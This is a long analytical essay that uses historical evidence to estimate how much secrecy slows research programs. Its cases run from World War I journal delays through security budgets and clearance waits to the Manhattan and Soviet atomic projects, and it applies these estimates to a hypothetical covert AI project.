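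Iaria and colleagues used the date stamps on journals at Harvard's library to measure how long foreign research took to arrive. Before World War I, a leading German chemistry journal arrived about 26 days after publication. The delay was about 500 days in 1917 and still about 100 days in the early 1920s. The British journal *Nature* took 10 days before the war and 27 at worst. Scientists held 443 large international congresses between 1900 and 1914 and only seven from 1915 to 1918.

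Iaria and colleagues combined lists of the world's university professors, including 15,891 scientists in five fields in 1914, with papers from 160 leading journals. Citations of recent research from the enemy camp fell by about 85 percent relative to citations of research from home. Ignorance of the new work explains this drop better than a patriotic refusal to cite enemy papers, because such a refusal should also have reduced citations of enemy papers from before the war, and those did not fall disproportionately.

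They then compared fields that had depended on top research from the other camp with fields that had depended on research from home. In the Unitedases, biochemistry had depended on the other camp and biology on home research. Their estimates imply that American biochemists published about 30 percent fewer papers a year after 1914 than they would have if their output had kept pace with the biologists'. Dependence on the most-cited 1 percent of foreign research did at least twice as much harm as dependence on the top 3 percent. The number of papers also fell far more among scientists with above-average output, which suggests that the best scientists make the most use of the best work by others.

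The isolated scientists also produced fewer new ideas that others used. Iaria and colleagues counted words that scientists had introduced in paper titles, such as "magnetron" and "superconductor", and searched for them in 2.5 million American patents granted between 1920 and 1979. Scientists who had relied on research from the other camp introduced fewer such words, and fewer that later appeared in patents. They also produced less work that earned Nobel Prize nominations.

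The main reason to doubt the 30 percent figure is that war disrupts science in many ways besides cutting off journals. For example, chemists worked on poison gas, and some scientists died. Iaria and colleagues got similar results when they left out chemists, allowed for separate changes over time in each field within each camp, and counted only papers in journals from the scientist's own camp. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries and found that scientists who relied on foreign research had not died at an unusual rate. These checks make it hard to attribute the result to the war in general. They can't separate the effect of late journals from that of canceled conferences and broken friendships, because all three happened together.

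### The opening of Soviet science

The end of the Cold War provides a test of the reverse case, because it reconnected scientists who had been separated for decades. Abramitzky and Sin (2014) examined 800,000 book translations in *Book Translations as Idea Flows*. After communism collapsed in Eastern Europe, translations from Western languages into those of communist countries rose fourfold and soon reached Western levels. Translations between the languages of communist countries fell by two thirds. The shift was greater in the applied and social sciences than in other fields, and more complete in the Baltic and satellite states than in the rest of the former Soviet Union.

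These figures show that the old barriers had held back a large flow of ideas. But they count translations rather than research results, so they don't measure how much the barriers had slowed research. Part of the increase also reflects the new market for books, because publishers became free to print what would sell.

Mathematics comes closer to a test of research itself, because Soviet mathematicians were very good and had worked largely apart from the West. *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis, 2013) treats the Soviet collapse as a sudden release of hidden research and compares subfields of theoretical mathematics where Soviet work had been strong with those where it had been weak. After 1990, research teams grew more in the Soviet-strong subfields, and mathematicians there cited more Soviet work. Agrawal and colleagues think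 the released work gave mathematicians more to learn, so each specialized more and relied on coauthors for the rest.

Teams may also have grown because Soviet mathematicians who moved abroad became available as coauthors. In the published version, *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry* (2016), Agrawal and colleagues report that teams also grew outside the United States, so emigration to America can't fully explain the change. Larger teams show that the new knowledge changed how mathematicians worked, but they don't show that mathematicians solved problems sooner.

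In 2012, Borjas and Doran published a study of the large influx of Soviet mathematicians after 1992. They tracked mathematicians through international records of their publications, citations and employers. American mathematicians whose research overlapped with that of the newcomers became less productive. They were more likely to move to lower-quality institutions or stop publishing, and less likely to write a major paper. Soviet immigrants made up for the lost American output, but Borjas and Doran found no evidence that the immigrants greatly increased total output.

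This is compatible with the boycott study, where isolation reduced output, because the Soviet mathematicians brought competition as well as ideas. Suppose, for illustration, that the journals in a subfield print 100 papers a year, all by Americans, and newcomers then win 20 of the places. American output falls by a fifth and the total stays at 100, but the journals add more to the subfield's knowledge if the 20 new papers are better than the ones they replaced. Some Americans may also have been working on theorems that someone in Moscow had already proved. If they learned of the proofs and dropped the work, they published less, but the missing papers would only have duplicated existing results.

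The number of papers by people already in a field is therefore a poor measure of what the field gains from contact. Borjas and Doran's result is hard to use as evidence about secrecy mainly because competition for limited jobs and journal space increased at the same time as new ideas arrived, and Borjas and Doran cannot fully separate the two effects. The staff of a secret weapons program don't compete with outsiders for journal space, so losing outside ideas matters more to them than relief from competition.

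### What carries over to a covert program

Most of the people harmed in these studies could not read somebody else's work. Covert staff can still read published work, so they should avoid much of the harm to the American biochemists. If a project needed a fixed amount of research and its staff worked at 70 percent of their normal rate, it would take $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ times as long, a fractional delay $s$ of 0.43. For a program with a good library, that probably overstates the delay from losing outside contact alone. It isn't a strict upper limit, because the biologists in the comparison also lost some foreign contact, and a count of papers is only a rough proxy for progress on a weapon.

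None of these studies includes a group like the covert staff, who have prompt access to journals but no contact with the people who write in them. De Rassenfosse and colleagues' result on distance suggests that contact can partly replace documents, but it doesn't show how well documents can replace contact, which depends on how much the work relies on tacit knowledge.

The two studies of secrecy orders come closest to measuring how much a program loses when outsiders can't criticize or improve its work, a loss Kantrowitz did not estimate. The results for contractors suggest that a large group of trusted insiders can make up for part of this loss. A small covert team has no such group, but this hardly matters while it is copying published methods, because outsiders are still improving them. It matters more once the team moves beyond published methods and has to find and correct its own mistakes.

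## Administrative records of what security and hidden sites cost

Patent and journal data show what outsiders lose because of secrecy. Researchers can use budgets, personnel statistics and construction records to see what a secret program spends on its own secrecy. Officials kept these records to pay bills and prevent leaks, and few tried to measure how much secrecy slowed the work.

### What officials and scientists blamed on classification

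*Security Classification of Information*, Quist's handbook for the officials who decide what the US Department of Energy keeps secret, lists many ways classification can do harm, including repeated experiments, weak review, trouble recruiting, and ideas that never reach another field. Quist adds that scientists work partly for the respect of their peers, and that those whose work few peers can see may lose motivation and let their standards slip.

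Quist also writes that news often reaches open laboratories through "gatekeepers", well-connected people who talk to outsiders and then tell their colleagues what they heard. In classified fields, he writes, most information moves through written reports, and a 1973 study he cites found no sign of gatekeepers. He suggests that need-to-know rules may be the reason, since a gatekeeper with the right clearance may still not be allowed to hear about a colleague's problem.

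Most of Quist's evidence consists of statements by scientists and officials, many of whom disliked secrecy rules, but he also gives some concrete cases. In one, the British navy kept both the candidates and the selection process secret when it chose a system for aiming its guns in 1912 and 1913. It picked the worse system and suffered for it at the Battle of Jutland.

A task force of the Defense Science Board (1970), which advises the Pentagon, called for "major surgery" on the department's secrecy rules. The physicist Frederick Seitz led the group, and Edward Teller was a member. The task force guessed that tightly held information stays secret for about five years on average, and warned against counting on more than one year for anything vital. It thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information and be better off.

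The task force was especially critical of special access programs, which admit only approved people, even among those with the right clearance. It thought these limits would probably seriously harm difficult technical work. During the Second World War, most of the best American scientists worked full time on secret research, so even a restricted project could draw on varied talent. By 1970, most of the best scientists worked elsewhere. Most of the best AI researchers would also be outside a covert AI project unless its sponsor could quietly hire a large share of the field.

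The task force had little evidence for how much classification slowed research. It noted that American microwave electronics and computing pulled further ahead after the government released wartime research in 1946, and that work on civilian reactors sped up after declassification in the 1950s. But both fields also had eager customers and plenty of money. One member predicted that American weapons research would be little better than mediocre within ten years if current trends continued. He was too pessimistic about at least one field, since American engineers secretly flew the first stealth aircraft seven years later.

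### Security as a share of a program's budget

The task force did not consider what security costs in money. The Joint Security Commission (1994), in *Understanding Security Costs*, did try to find out. The secretary of defense and the director of central intelligence had appointed it to review American security practices. It collected these figures for direct security costs, such as guards, locks, alarms and document clerks:

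| Type of program | Direct security costs as a share of operating costs |
|---|---|
| Unclassified | 0.5 to 1% |
| Classified, existence acknowledged | 1 to 3% |
| Existence not acknowledged | 3 to 10% |

One manager of a special access program thought the share could reach 40 percent. The unacknowledged programs are the closest of the three to a covert project, especially since some used cover stories. But they still had the support of American law, known defense contractors and a large supply of vetted staff.

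A share of the budget can be converted into time if the budget is fixed. Suppose an unclassified project spends \$100 million a year for ten years, with 1 percent going to security. It spends \$99 million a year on research, or \$990 million in total. An unacknowledged project with the same annual budget spends 10 percent on security, which leaves \$90 million a year for research. It needs 990/90 = 11 years to do the same work. In general, if $h_0$ is the security share in the open project and $h$ the share in the secret one, the fractional delay from secrecy is

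$$s = \frac{1-h_0}{1-h} - 1.$$

For $h_0 = 0.01$ and $h = 0.10$, this gives $s = 0.10$, a delay of 10 percent. The delay is about 2 percent if $h$ is 3 percent, the bottom of the range for unacknowledged programs, and 65 percent if $h$ is the manager's 40 percent.

Quist repeats an even higher estimate, that information security can account for up to half the cost of a classified development project. That would nearly double the time. But his source is a congressional document from 1952, and he doesn't explain how the figure was calculated. The commission's range is more recent and is based on at least some data, so 10 percent is a better guess than 50 for the direct costs of an unacknowledged program.

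The calculation assumes that money limits progress. A rich sponsor can add \$10 million a year for guards and finish on time, so secrecy adds expense but no delay. If the project is short of experts instead, secrecy slows it mainly through the hours they spend on security, which are mostly missing from the commission's figures. Earlier surveys of contractors had tried and failed to measure the time employees spent filling in security questionnaires and escorting visitors.

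The commission compared security costs to an iceberg and thought the hidden part, made up of inefficiency and lost opportunities, might be very large. One contractor's employees had to change planes on the way to Boston so that nobody would connect their company with a sensitive site there. The company's accounts would include the airfare but probably not the time the employees lost.

### National spending on classification

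The Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises classification across the US government, used to publish an annual estimate of the system's total cost. The estimate was \$5.2 billion for fiscal year 2000 (Quist), \$9.93 billion for 2009 (FAS, *Secrecy Costs 2009*, 2010) and more than \$18.39 billion for fiscal 2017 (infoDOCKET, 2018). The 2017 figure is roughly 3 percent of US defense spending that year, but the classification system also covers embassies, intelligence agencies and much else besides weapons research.

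These totals were never very reliable. FAS's *Classification Costs* (2009) reports that six intelligence agencies, including the CIA and the NSA, had classified their cost estimates. ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025) gives no total, because the agencies' figures changed too much from year to year to support firm conclusions. For example, agencies reported spending \$1.5 billion on clearance investigations in fiscal 2021, about \$300 million in 2023 and \$983 million in 2024. ISOO couldn't tell whether spending had changed that much or the agencies had changed how they counted.

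Even a perfect total of spending on classification would be little help in estimating delay. Spending can rise because agencies keep more secrets, buy better computer security, or pay higher prices, whether or not the average secret project takes longer than it used to.

### Waiting for a clearance

Clearance times come closer to measuring delay directly, since a new employee usually can't do the secret part of the job until the government approves. In the first quarter of fiscal 2026, employees of American defense contractors waited 227 days for a Top Secret clearance and 156 days for a Secret one, excluding the slowest tenth of cases, according to ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026). Officials now average all cases, and ClearanceJobs puts the latest figures at 243 and 197 days. Of the 243 days, the investigation takes 97 and the decision that follows takes 126.

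The older statistics were probably too optimistic for another reason. *Personnel Security Clearances* (Government Accountability Office, 2025) examined records from seven agencies and found that 86 percent of the data on waiting times were inaccurate, a third of them by 20 percent or more. It also found that many of the government's published figures for 2020 to 2024 understated the wait.

An eight-month wait for clearances slows a program most at the start, when nobody has one, and again each time somebody leaves, so the program doesn't simply finish eight months late. If a typical employee stays five years and the job then stands empty for eight months, it is vacant for 8 months out of every 68, and the work takes about 13 percent longer. A manager can avoid most of this delay by hiring early, giving newcomers unclassified tasks or recruiting people who already hold clearances.

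Many federal workers also start before the final vetting decision, about 80 percent according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). That figure covers government vetting in general, including jobs with no access to secrets, and only about half of the agencies supplied data the previous quarter, so the share among weapons scientists could be much lower.

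Part of the delay comes from poor administration, which a government can fix without giving up any secrets. In the early 1990s, a contractor needed to move 170 employees to a project for the Defense Intelligence Agency. All of them already had clearances, but the agency insisted on new paperwork and a new decision for each person. After six months it had processed only 32. The Performance Accountability Council now reports that approving such a transfer within the defense department takes about two days. The sponsor of a covert project could presumably speed up vetting in the same way, but it would still have to turn away good candidates it didn't trust. Clearance statistics don't measure how good those candidates were.

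### Paperwork in the Lithuanian KGB

In *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), the economic historian Mark Harrison used the archive of the KGB, the Soviet security police, in Soviet Lithuania to measure some of the work that American accounts leave out. Soviet officials had to register each secret document, record who held it, and certify that they had returned or destroyed it. The registers and certificates were also secret, so officials had to track those too.

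By Harrison's count, about a third of the KGB branch's paperwork existed to account for other secret papers. If a research laboratory lost a third of its working time this way, its work would take 50 percent longer. But the share of paperwork can overstate the share of working time, because an officer can sign a receipt in seconds and spend a week on an intelligence report. The KGB also enforced the secrecy rules for everyone else, so it probably had more of this paperwork than a design bureau did.

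In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), Harrison extends the argument to the whole Soviet state. He describes a trade-off between secrecy and state capacity, a government's ability to get things done. Some secrecy makes a state more capable, but the Soviet Union was far more secretive than that. Officials put off decisions for fear of breaking secrecy rules, and leaders were often poorly informed. Harrison thinks the leaders accepted a less capable state because secrecy helped them stay in power.

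If he is right, a government's willingness to keep a program secret doesn't show that secrecy does the program little harm, since its leaders may value secrecy for unrelated reasons. The trade-off he describes is harder to apply to a single project. Leaders who want a weapon badly enough can exempt its managers from rules that slow everyone else, and a state that is inefficient overall can still run a few efficient programs.

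### Hidden factories in China

China's Third Front is the largest example of moving industry to hard-to-find places. From 1964, fearing war with the United States and later with the Soviet Union, China's leaders invested heavily in this secret program to build a second industrial base deep in the interior. Planners ordered that factories be built near mountains, spread out and hidden, in caves if necessary. Workers often had to build the roads, housing and power supply before they could produce anything, and parts of a single factory could be several valleys apart.

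Barry Naughton's *The Third Front* (1988) concludes that Chinese industrial output was 10 to 15 percent lower than it would have been without the program. The figure depends on a rough estimate of what the same investment would have produced in better locations. It covers all of Chinese industry, most of which was never hidden, so it can't serve as a value of $s$ for one project. The loss per hidden factory must have been much larger than 15 percent, but some of it came from hasty planning and the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution.

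The 816 nuclear plant, near Fuling in southwestern China, was an extreme case. In 1967, soldiers began hollowing out a mountain for a reactor that would make plutonium for bombs. More than 60,000 people worked on the plant, and many died. The government canceled it in 1984, when most of the construction was finished but the reactor had not yet run. It kept the site secret until 2002 and later opened it to tourists.

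China also built a plutonium plant above ground at Guangyuan, in the same part of the country. According to Hui Zhang's *China's Fissile Material Production and Stockpile* (2017), construction there began in 1969 and the reactor was running by the end of 1973. Both plants were secret Third Front projects, so the comparison suggests that tunneling caused much of the delay at 816. But the comparison is imperfect, because the government wanted Guangyuan finished quickly and probably gave it people and equipment that 816 could have used.

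Neither comparison separates hiding a site from protecting it against attack. The designers of 816 wanted it to survive a nuclear strike, which takes far more rock and concrete than blocking a satellite's view. A factory spread over several valleys is harder to bomb, but it may be easier to notice than one ordinary building in an industrial suburb. A covert AI project might need only to avoid notice, and a plausible cover story and an ordinary warehouse could be enough for that. If its sponsor also feared an airstrike after discovery, the Chinese experience would be more relevant, and the project might take years longer to build.

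### Ideas that never met

Accounts are worst at recording the harm that Quist and the 1970 task force worried about most. Suppose a program spends \$10 million on security and \$90 million on research, and then secrecy leads two teams to unknowingly repeat each other's experiments, doubling the research bill to \$180 million. The accountants will record the extra \$90 million as research. Security's share of spending falls from 10 percent to about 5, so the program looks more efficient even though secrecy has nearly doubled its total cost.

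A historian with access to both teams' notebooks could find the repeated experiments. Missed ideas are harder to find, because there is no record of a conversation that didn't happen, and the manager may believe that the unsolved problem was just difficult. Gross could estimate how many inventions were missing after the wartime secrecy orders because he had thousands of similar patents to compare, but the accounts of a single program provide no such comparison.

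## The Manhattan Project

Scientists complained during the Manhattan Project that some conversations were forbidden, and the physicist Leo Szilard estimated that these restrictions had delayed the work by eighteen months. He had a grievance and a political cause when he made that estimate, and other episodes point to smaller or unmeasured delays.

### Who knew what

Restrictions on discussion began before the Army took over the project. In the fall of 1940, officials barred groups working on related uranium problems from exchanging views freely, according to *Proposed Conversation with Bush* (Szilard, 1944). Szilard prepared the memo for a meeting with Vannevar Bush, who directed American war research. General Leslie Groves took charge in September 1942 and applied the rule across a much larger organization. A laboratory in Chicago developed reactors, and plants at Hanford, Washington, used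 them to make plutonium. Plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, separated uranium-235, the rare form of uranium that can explode, from the common form. Los Alamos, in New Mexico, designed the bombs.

Workers could discuss their jobs only with designated supervisors, according to the Nuclear Museum. Nobody could travel between sites without Groves's permission. Badge colors showed how much a person was allowed to know. According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Security and Secrecy*, construction workers and junior engineers usually wore red or blue badges, while leading scientists wore white ones and generally knew that the goal was an atomic bomb.

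Groves also kept the project secret from most of the government. In *General Kenneth Nichols's Interview Part 3*, from Voices of the Manhattan Project, his deputy Kenneth Nichols recalled that the project's money was in ordinary parts of the War Department budget, and that the department's budget officer knew its purpose. Groves told Voices of the Manhattan Project that, as far as he knew, Harry Truman had heard nothing about the project until becoming president.

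Sites exchanged information, but often only as answers to set questions. Szilard called this the "question-answer game" and gave the spacing of the Hanford reactors as an example. If engineers from DuPont, the company building the plant, asked the Chicago scientists for a safe distance between reactors, the scientists would assume the worst and answer ten miles. Szilard thought they would have given a very different answer if DuPont had shown them the whole problem and asked for a sensible compromise between safety, materials and time.

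Los Alamos was the main exception to compartmentalization. Its director, J. Robert Oppenheimer, insisted that scientists needed weekly colloquia and other open discussion to solve the difficult problems. Groves accepted this for the senior scientists, as long as the talk stayed "inside the fence". Censors read the laboratory's mail, and its contacts with other sites remained restricted.

### Szilard's eighteen months

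Szilard had helped to start the American work in 1939. His main example of lost time comes from Columbia University, where he and Enrico Fermi studied fission while Harold Urey worked on separating uranium. Because the two groups could not talk properly, Szilard wrote, nobody in them realized that separated uranium-235 would make a bomb of small weight. British physicists did realize it, and their government told the Americans in mid-1941. Szilard's memo lists four other cases:

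| What came late | Szilard's explanation | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing that a small uranium-235 bomb was possible | The fission and separation groups could not talk freely | Fall 1940 to mid-1941 |
| Using magnesium to make uranium metal | Nobody told him that Urey's project had the starting material | 1941 to mid-1942 |
| Theoretical work on setting off the bomb | Officials withheld information from Edward Teller | No figure |
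| Realizing that plutonium had to be very pure | Officials stopped Szilard and Teller from discussing it | Six months |
| Developing centrifuges to separate uranium | Westinghouse engineers could not tell key colleagues why the work mattered | No figure |

These delays overlapped, so they can't be added together. Szilard also described delays that had more to do with management. The Army spent four months with an engineering firm that the Chicago scientists thought unsuitable from the start, and a decision to move an experimental reactor to Tennessee set the work back another five. He partly blamed compartmentalization, which prevented scientists on different projects from meeting, agreeing on advice and putting it on record. Secrecy may not explain all of this lost time, because officials can ignore good advice in an open program too.

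Szilard's figure of eighteen months comes from his testimony to a Senate committee on December 10, 1945, which Leviero reported in *Army, Navy Shape Bomb Test at Sea*. Szilard said that if the Americans had understood in the fall of 1940 what the British told them in 1941, they would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe. According to an Associated Press report of the same hearing, his best guess for when they would have had them was "about the spring of 1944", roughly fifteen months before the first test in July 1945. The delay in understanding accounts for only about nine months, and the reports of his testimony don't show how he got from nine to eighteen.

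The two figures imply very different delays from secrecy. The work took 57 months from October 1940 to the test. If compartmentalization caused eighteen of those, the work would otherwise have taken 39 months, so the fractional delay $s$ is 18/39, or about 0.46. If it caused only nine, $s$ is 9/48, or about 0.19.

Even nine months may overstate the delay caused by secrecy. Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists in Birmingham, worked out in March 1940 that a small bomb was possible. American physicists had missed this even though they could still talk to each other, because the restrictions Szilard blamed came half a year later. By Szilard's account, the American work also had too little money until December 1941, so an earlier insight would have helped only if it had also persuaded the government to pay. And when the British conclusions arrived, Lyman Briggs, who chaired the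 American uranium committee, locked the reports in a safe, according to an encyclopedia article, *S 1 Executive Committee*. It took a visit from another British-based physicist, Mark Oliphant, to bring the conclusions to the Americans' attention.

Szilard was not a neutral witness. Officials had kept him off a committee in 1940 because he was not a long-standing American citizen, and they had never supported the reactor design he favored. Army security officers suspected him of disloyalty. By the time he testified, many project scientists were fighting the May-Johnson bill. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, they thought the bill would keep nuclear research under military control. A large estimate of the harm from Army secrecy helped their case. The committee's chairman suggested that Groves might want to rebut the testimony.

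Szilard's judgment of the project was also uneven. In February 1944 he gave the Hanford reactors hardly better than even odds of running for a reasonable time, and he doubted that the odds were better for Oak Ridge's gaseous diffusion plant, but both worked. The Oak Ridge plant separated uranium by pumping it as a gas through porous barriers. He also complained that DuPont's caution was wasting time. When the first large Hanford reactor stalled in September 1944 because a fission by-product was absorbing neutrons, the engineers could restart it only because DuPont had left room for more fuel than the physicists had asked for. Szilard was right, though, that the centrifuge had promise, and decades later it became the standard way to enrich uranium.

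Szilard's best evidence is probably the effect of secrecy on people he worked with. After officials told him to stop talking to Teller, who had not been cleared, he suggested that Teller continue working on the problem alone. Teller was too shaken, and returned to it only after joining Oppenheimer's project. Szilard also wrote that one could almost plot the morale of the Chicago scientists by counting the lighted office windows after dinner, and that by early 1944 the windows were dark.

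### Condon's resignation

Edward Condon, a physicist from the electrical company Westinghouse, came to Los Alamos in the spring of 1943 as Oppenheimer's second-in-command and left within about six weeks. In his resignation letter to Oppenheimer, dated April 26, he wrote that the security rules would depress him so much that he would be of little use. An encyclopedia article, *Edward Condon*, traces his departure to Groves's objection to a discussion between Oppenheimer and Arthur Compton, who directed the Chicago laboratory. Condon was upset that Oppenheimer did not stand up to Groves.

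More than twenty years later, in the AIP oral history interview *Edward Condon*, Condon gave a longer list of reasons for leaving Los Alamos. Some concerned secrecy. Staff could not contact suppliers directly, and sending orders by teletype to a purchasing officer in Los Angeles caused delays. Groves was also talking of keeping everyone inside the fence until six months after the war, and Condon's daughter would have had to live outside because there was no high school inside. But Condon also mentioned the shortage of water and power, pressure to accept an Army commission, and the radar work waiting for him at Westinghouse. He said he could not be sure which reason had been decisive.

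Nobody estimated how much Condon's departure delayed the work, but the delay was probably small. He rejoined the project that September at Ernest Lawrence's laboratory in Berkeley, which was developing a magnetic method of separating uranium, and stayed until February 1945.

He found a clearer case of delay there. A young theorist named Rossi Lomanitz had done most of the calculations for shaping the magnetic fields. Security officers distrusted his politics and had him drafted into the Army a few weeks before Condon arrived. Lomanitz had kept much of the theory in his head, and his notes were a jumble of calculations on the backs of envelopes, so Condon had to reconstruct it from scratch. He gave no figure for the time this took. The security officers apparently didn't realize how much the work depended on Lomanitz's tacit knowledge.

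### Abelson's thermal diffusion plant

Working for the Navy, Philip Abelson developed another way to enrich uranium. He put a liquid uranium compound between a hot wall and a cold one, and the lighter uranium collected near the hot wall and rose. A single plant could enrich uranium only slightly, but it needed little except steam and tall pipes.

President Roosevelt had made the bomb an Army program and ordered the Navy kept out of its deliberations, according to a government history, OSTI's *The Navy and Thermal Diffusion*. Groves was therefore out of date on Abelson's progress when Oppenheimer wrote to him in late April 1944 to recommend a closer look. Oppenheimer suggested feeding Abelson's slightly enriched uranium into Oak Ridge's magnetic separation plant. Groves immediately saw the value of this and gave a contractor ninety days to bring into operation a plant with 2,142 columns, compared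 with 100 at Abelson's plant in Philadelphia.

The news reached Los Alamos by an irregular route, though accounts differ on which one. In the Nuclear Museum's *The S-50 Plant*, Abelson recalls being told to wait in the balcony of a Washington theater at 8 p.m., where he handed a summary to William Parsons, a naval officer from Los Alamos. According to the museum's biography of Abelson, he informed Oppenheimer through a memo to Teller.

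The delay occurred even though the project's leaders knew about Abelson's work. Bush and his deputy James Conant received reports on it in the summer of 1942, and Bush visited Abelson in January 1943. They and their reviewers judged thermal diffusion as a replacement for other methods, for which it was too slow, and missed its value as a first stage. More scientists might have noticed that value if more had known about the work, which is the kind of loss Szilard complained of. Compartmentalization contributed to the delay, but so did an error of judgment and a presidential order.

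OSTI gives no estimate of the time lost, but a rough upper limit can be calculated. Cameron Reed's *Liquid Thermal Diffusion during the Manhattan Project* (2011) reports that the thermal diffusion plant at Oak Ridge raised the share of uranium-235 from 0.72 to about 0.85 percent. If the magnetic plant's output rose in proportion, it would have needed about 85 percent (0.72/0.85) of the time to produce the same amount, so ten months of production would have taken eight and a half. Starting thermal diffusion a year earlier might therefore have brought the uranium bomb forward by several weeks. It would not have affected the plutonium bomb, the design tested in July 1945.

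### People who did not know what they were handling

Richard Feynman, who worked at Los Alamos as a young physicist, described a more dangerous gap in his 1975 lecture *Los Alamos from Below*. Los Alamos sent the physicist Emilio Segrè to Oak Ridge, where he saw workers moving large containers of uranium dissolved in water. They planned to handle enriched uranium the same way. The visit must have taken place in 1944 or early 1945, since Oak Ridge had little enriched uranium before then.

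Army officers at the plant knew roughly how much uranium-235 a bomb required and expected never to have that much in one place. They did not know that water slows neutrons and that slow neutrons are much more likely to split uranium-235. A far smaller amount dissolved in water can therefore start a chain reaction. The reaction could kill the people nearby and contaminate the building, though it would not explode like a bomb.

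Oppenheimer sent Feynman to explain the danger. Feynman told the officers that the staff could not follow safety rules reliably without understanding how neutrons behaved, and they let him explain. The engineers then redesigned parts of the plant. Feynman did not estimate how long this took. He was a famous storyteller recalling events thirty years later, but he had no obvious grudge against Groves. The main risk was an accident that might have closed a building for months. Because it never happened, a list of actual delays would omit it.

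In the same lecture, Feynman describes taking over a Los Alamos group of young soldiers who ran calculations on punched-card machines without knowing what the numbers were for. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them, they began working nights and inventing better methods. They completed nine problems in three months, compared with three in the previous nine months, a ninefold increase in rate. But Feynman had also become their supervisor, and the group had learned to run several problems through the machines at once, so knowing the purpose explains only part of the improvement.

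### Groves's defense

Groves thought compartmentalization made the project faster as well as safer. In his memoir *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), he called it the heart of security and wrote that it improved efficiency by making people "stick to their knitting". He argued that the project existed to produce a weapon, not to satisfy scientists' curiosity. The historian Goldberg (1995), in *Groves and the Scientists*, is sympathetic to this view and argues that Groves understood the scientists' work as one of many critical parts of the project. A physicist who wants to improve a design can see the benefit of another month's discussion more easily than the delay it causes at a factory waiting for blueprints.

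Nichols gave some evidence for Groves's view in *The Road to Trinity* (1987). The magnetic separation plant at Oak Ridge employed thousands of operators, many of them young women just out of high school, who watched dials and turned knobs without knowing what the machines made. Nichols bet Lawrence that the operators would produce more than Lawrence's scientists, and they did. The scientists kept stopping to investigate small fluctuations that the operators simply corrected.

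This is compatible with Feynman's story, because the operators had a routine task with a clear signal of success, while the soldiers had a changing task that rewarded invention. Shaw's review of group experiments found the same split between simple and complex problems. Groves effectively conceded this for complex problems when he let Los Alamos hold its colloquia.

His claim about leaks is harder to defend. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist who came with the British team, passed information to Soviet intelligence from New York and then from Los Alamos. Theodore Hall, a physicist still in his teens, and David Greenglass, an Army machinist, also gave information to the Soviets. George Koval, another Soviet agent, worked in radiation safety at Oak Ridge, which took him through many of its buildings. The spies' information helped Soviet designers copy the American plutonium bomb.

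Open discussion at Los Alamos may have helped Fuchs and Hall, but stricter compartments would not have stopped them, because both worked directly on the design they gave away. Compartments did limit others, such as Greenglass, who could supply only rough sketches and descriptions of parts he had seen. The Soviet Union got around these limits by recruiting several people and combining their reports.

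Szilard was at least as wrong about this as Groves. His 1944 memo claimed that no scientist in history had betrayed a government he worked for in wartime, but Fuchs was already meeting a Soviet courier in New York the month Szilard wrote it. Germany, the enemy Groves feared most at the start, seems to have learned almost nothing useful, but compartmentalization was not the only reason, because German intelligence was weak in the United States.

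### A rich program with no inspectors

The delays look small beside the project's overall pace. The first nuclear explosion came 34 months after Groves's appointment. The project had spent about \$2 billion by the end of 1945 and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Groves could draw on unlimited Treasury funds and recruit any specialist he needed, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Meet General Groves*. He obtained the highest wartime priority for scarce materials, and when copper ran short, the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver for electrical conductors.

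With such resources, Groves could pay for several routes to a bomb at once. If secrecy kept a good idea from reaching one uranium plant, another plant or the Hanford reactors might still produce bomb material on time. Much of the harm from secrecy was therefore extra spending rather than delay. A small covert project that relied on one method would have no such backup, and the same failure to share an idea might delay it by a year.

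The project also faced much less scrutiny than a government breaking a restraint deal would. Its factories and new towns were enormous, but no German aircraft could photograph Tennessee, and American newspapers cooperated with wartime censorship. When Truman, as a senator investigating war spending, asked about the project in 1943, the secretary of war asked him to leave it alone, and he did. After the war, according to Time's *The Atomic Age*, Groves told senators that controlling atomic weapons would require inspectors "who can go everywhere", even into private homes. He had never had to build anything under such inspection. A hidden computing cluster would have few of his advantages, though a national AI project on the Manhattan scale, which some people have proposed, would have many.

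The British group of 1940 and 1941 is a better comparison for a small covert team. Its work was also secret, but Szilard noted that its few members could discuss fission and isotope separation with each other, and they realized that a small bomb was possible before the larger and more divided American effort did. Theory and modest experiments were enough for this, but Oliphant told the Americans that Britain lacked the resources to build the bomb alone.

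## Soviet nuclear, rocket and biological weapons programs

The Soviet government hid its weapons programs behind closed towns, cover names, police supervision and strict limits on what workers could tell each other. Under these restrictions, scientists built an atomic bomb in four years and engineers launched the first satellite. The biological weapons program, however, spent its last two decades and a great deal of money trying to create a new generation of weapons, and failed. Secrecy was strict in all three programs, so it can't by itself explain why the biological one did so badly.

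### A copied atomic bomb

The physicist Igor Kurchatov took charge of a small Soviet atomic project in early 1943. Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin turned it into a crash program under Lavrentiy Beria, who ran the secret police. The first test came on August 29, 1949, about 48 months after that decision. The Manhattan Project took 34 months from Groves's appointment to its first test. Unlike the Manhattan Project, the Soviet program had a stolen design to copy and was based in a country that had been invaded.

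According to David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), the standard history of the Soviet bomb project, Kurchatov studied reports from spies in Britain and the United States in 1943 and told the government that they would let his team skip many laborious stages. Officials let very few other scientists see the reports, so Kurchatov could point colleagues toward a promising method but couldn't tell them how he knew about it. Fuchs's detailed description of the plutonium bomb followed in 1945. Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without this help, so espionage saved it roughly two or three years.

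The restrictions on the stolen papers probably cancelled out some of the time the papers saved. Beria suspected that the reports might be a trick, so he had scientists check them by experiment and calculation. Most of those scientists did not know that the Americans had already found the answers. The resulting delay is hard to estimate because a team building its first reactor has to learn to run it even with stolen information, so the repeated experiments were partly practice.

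A shortage of uranium probably held the Soviet bomb project back more than secrecy did. The country had very little uranium in 1945. According to Holloway, Kurchatov thought the roughly 100 tons of uranium compounds that Soviet search teams took from Germany had saved about a year.

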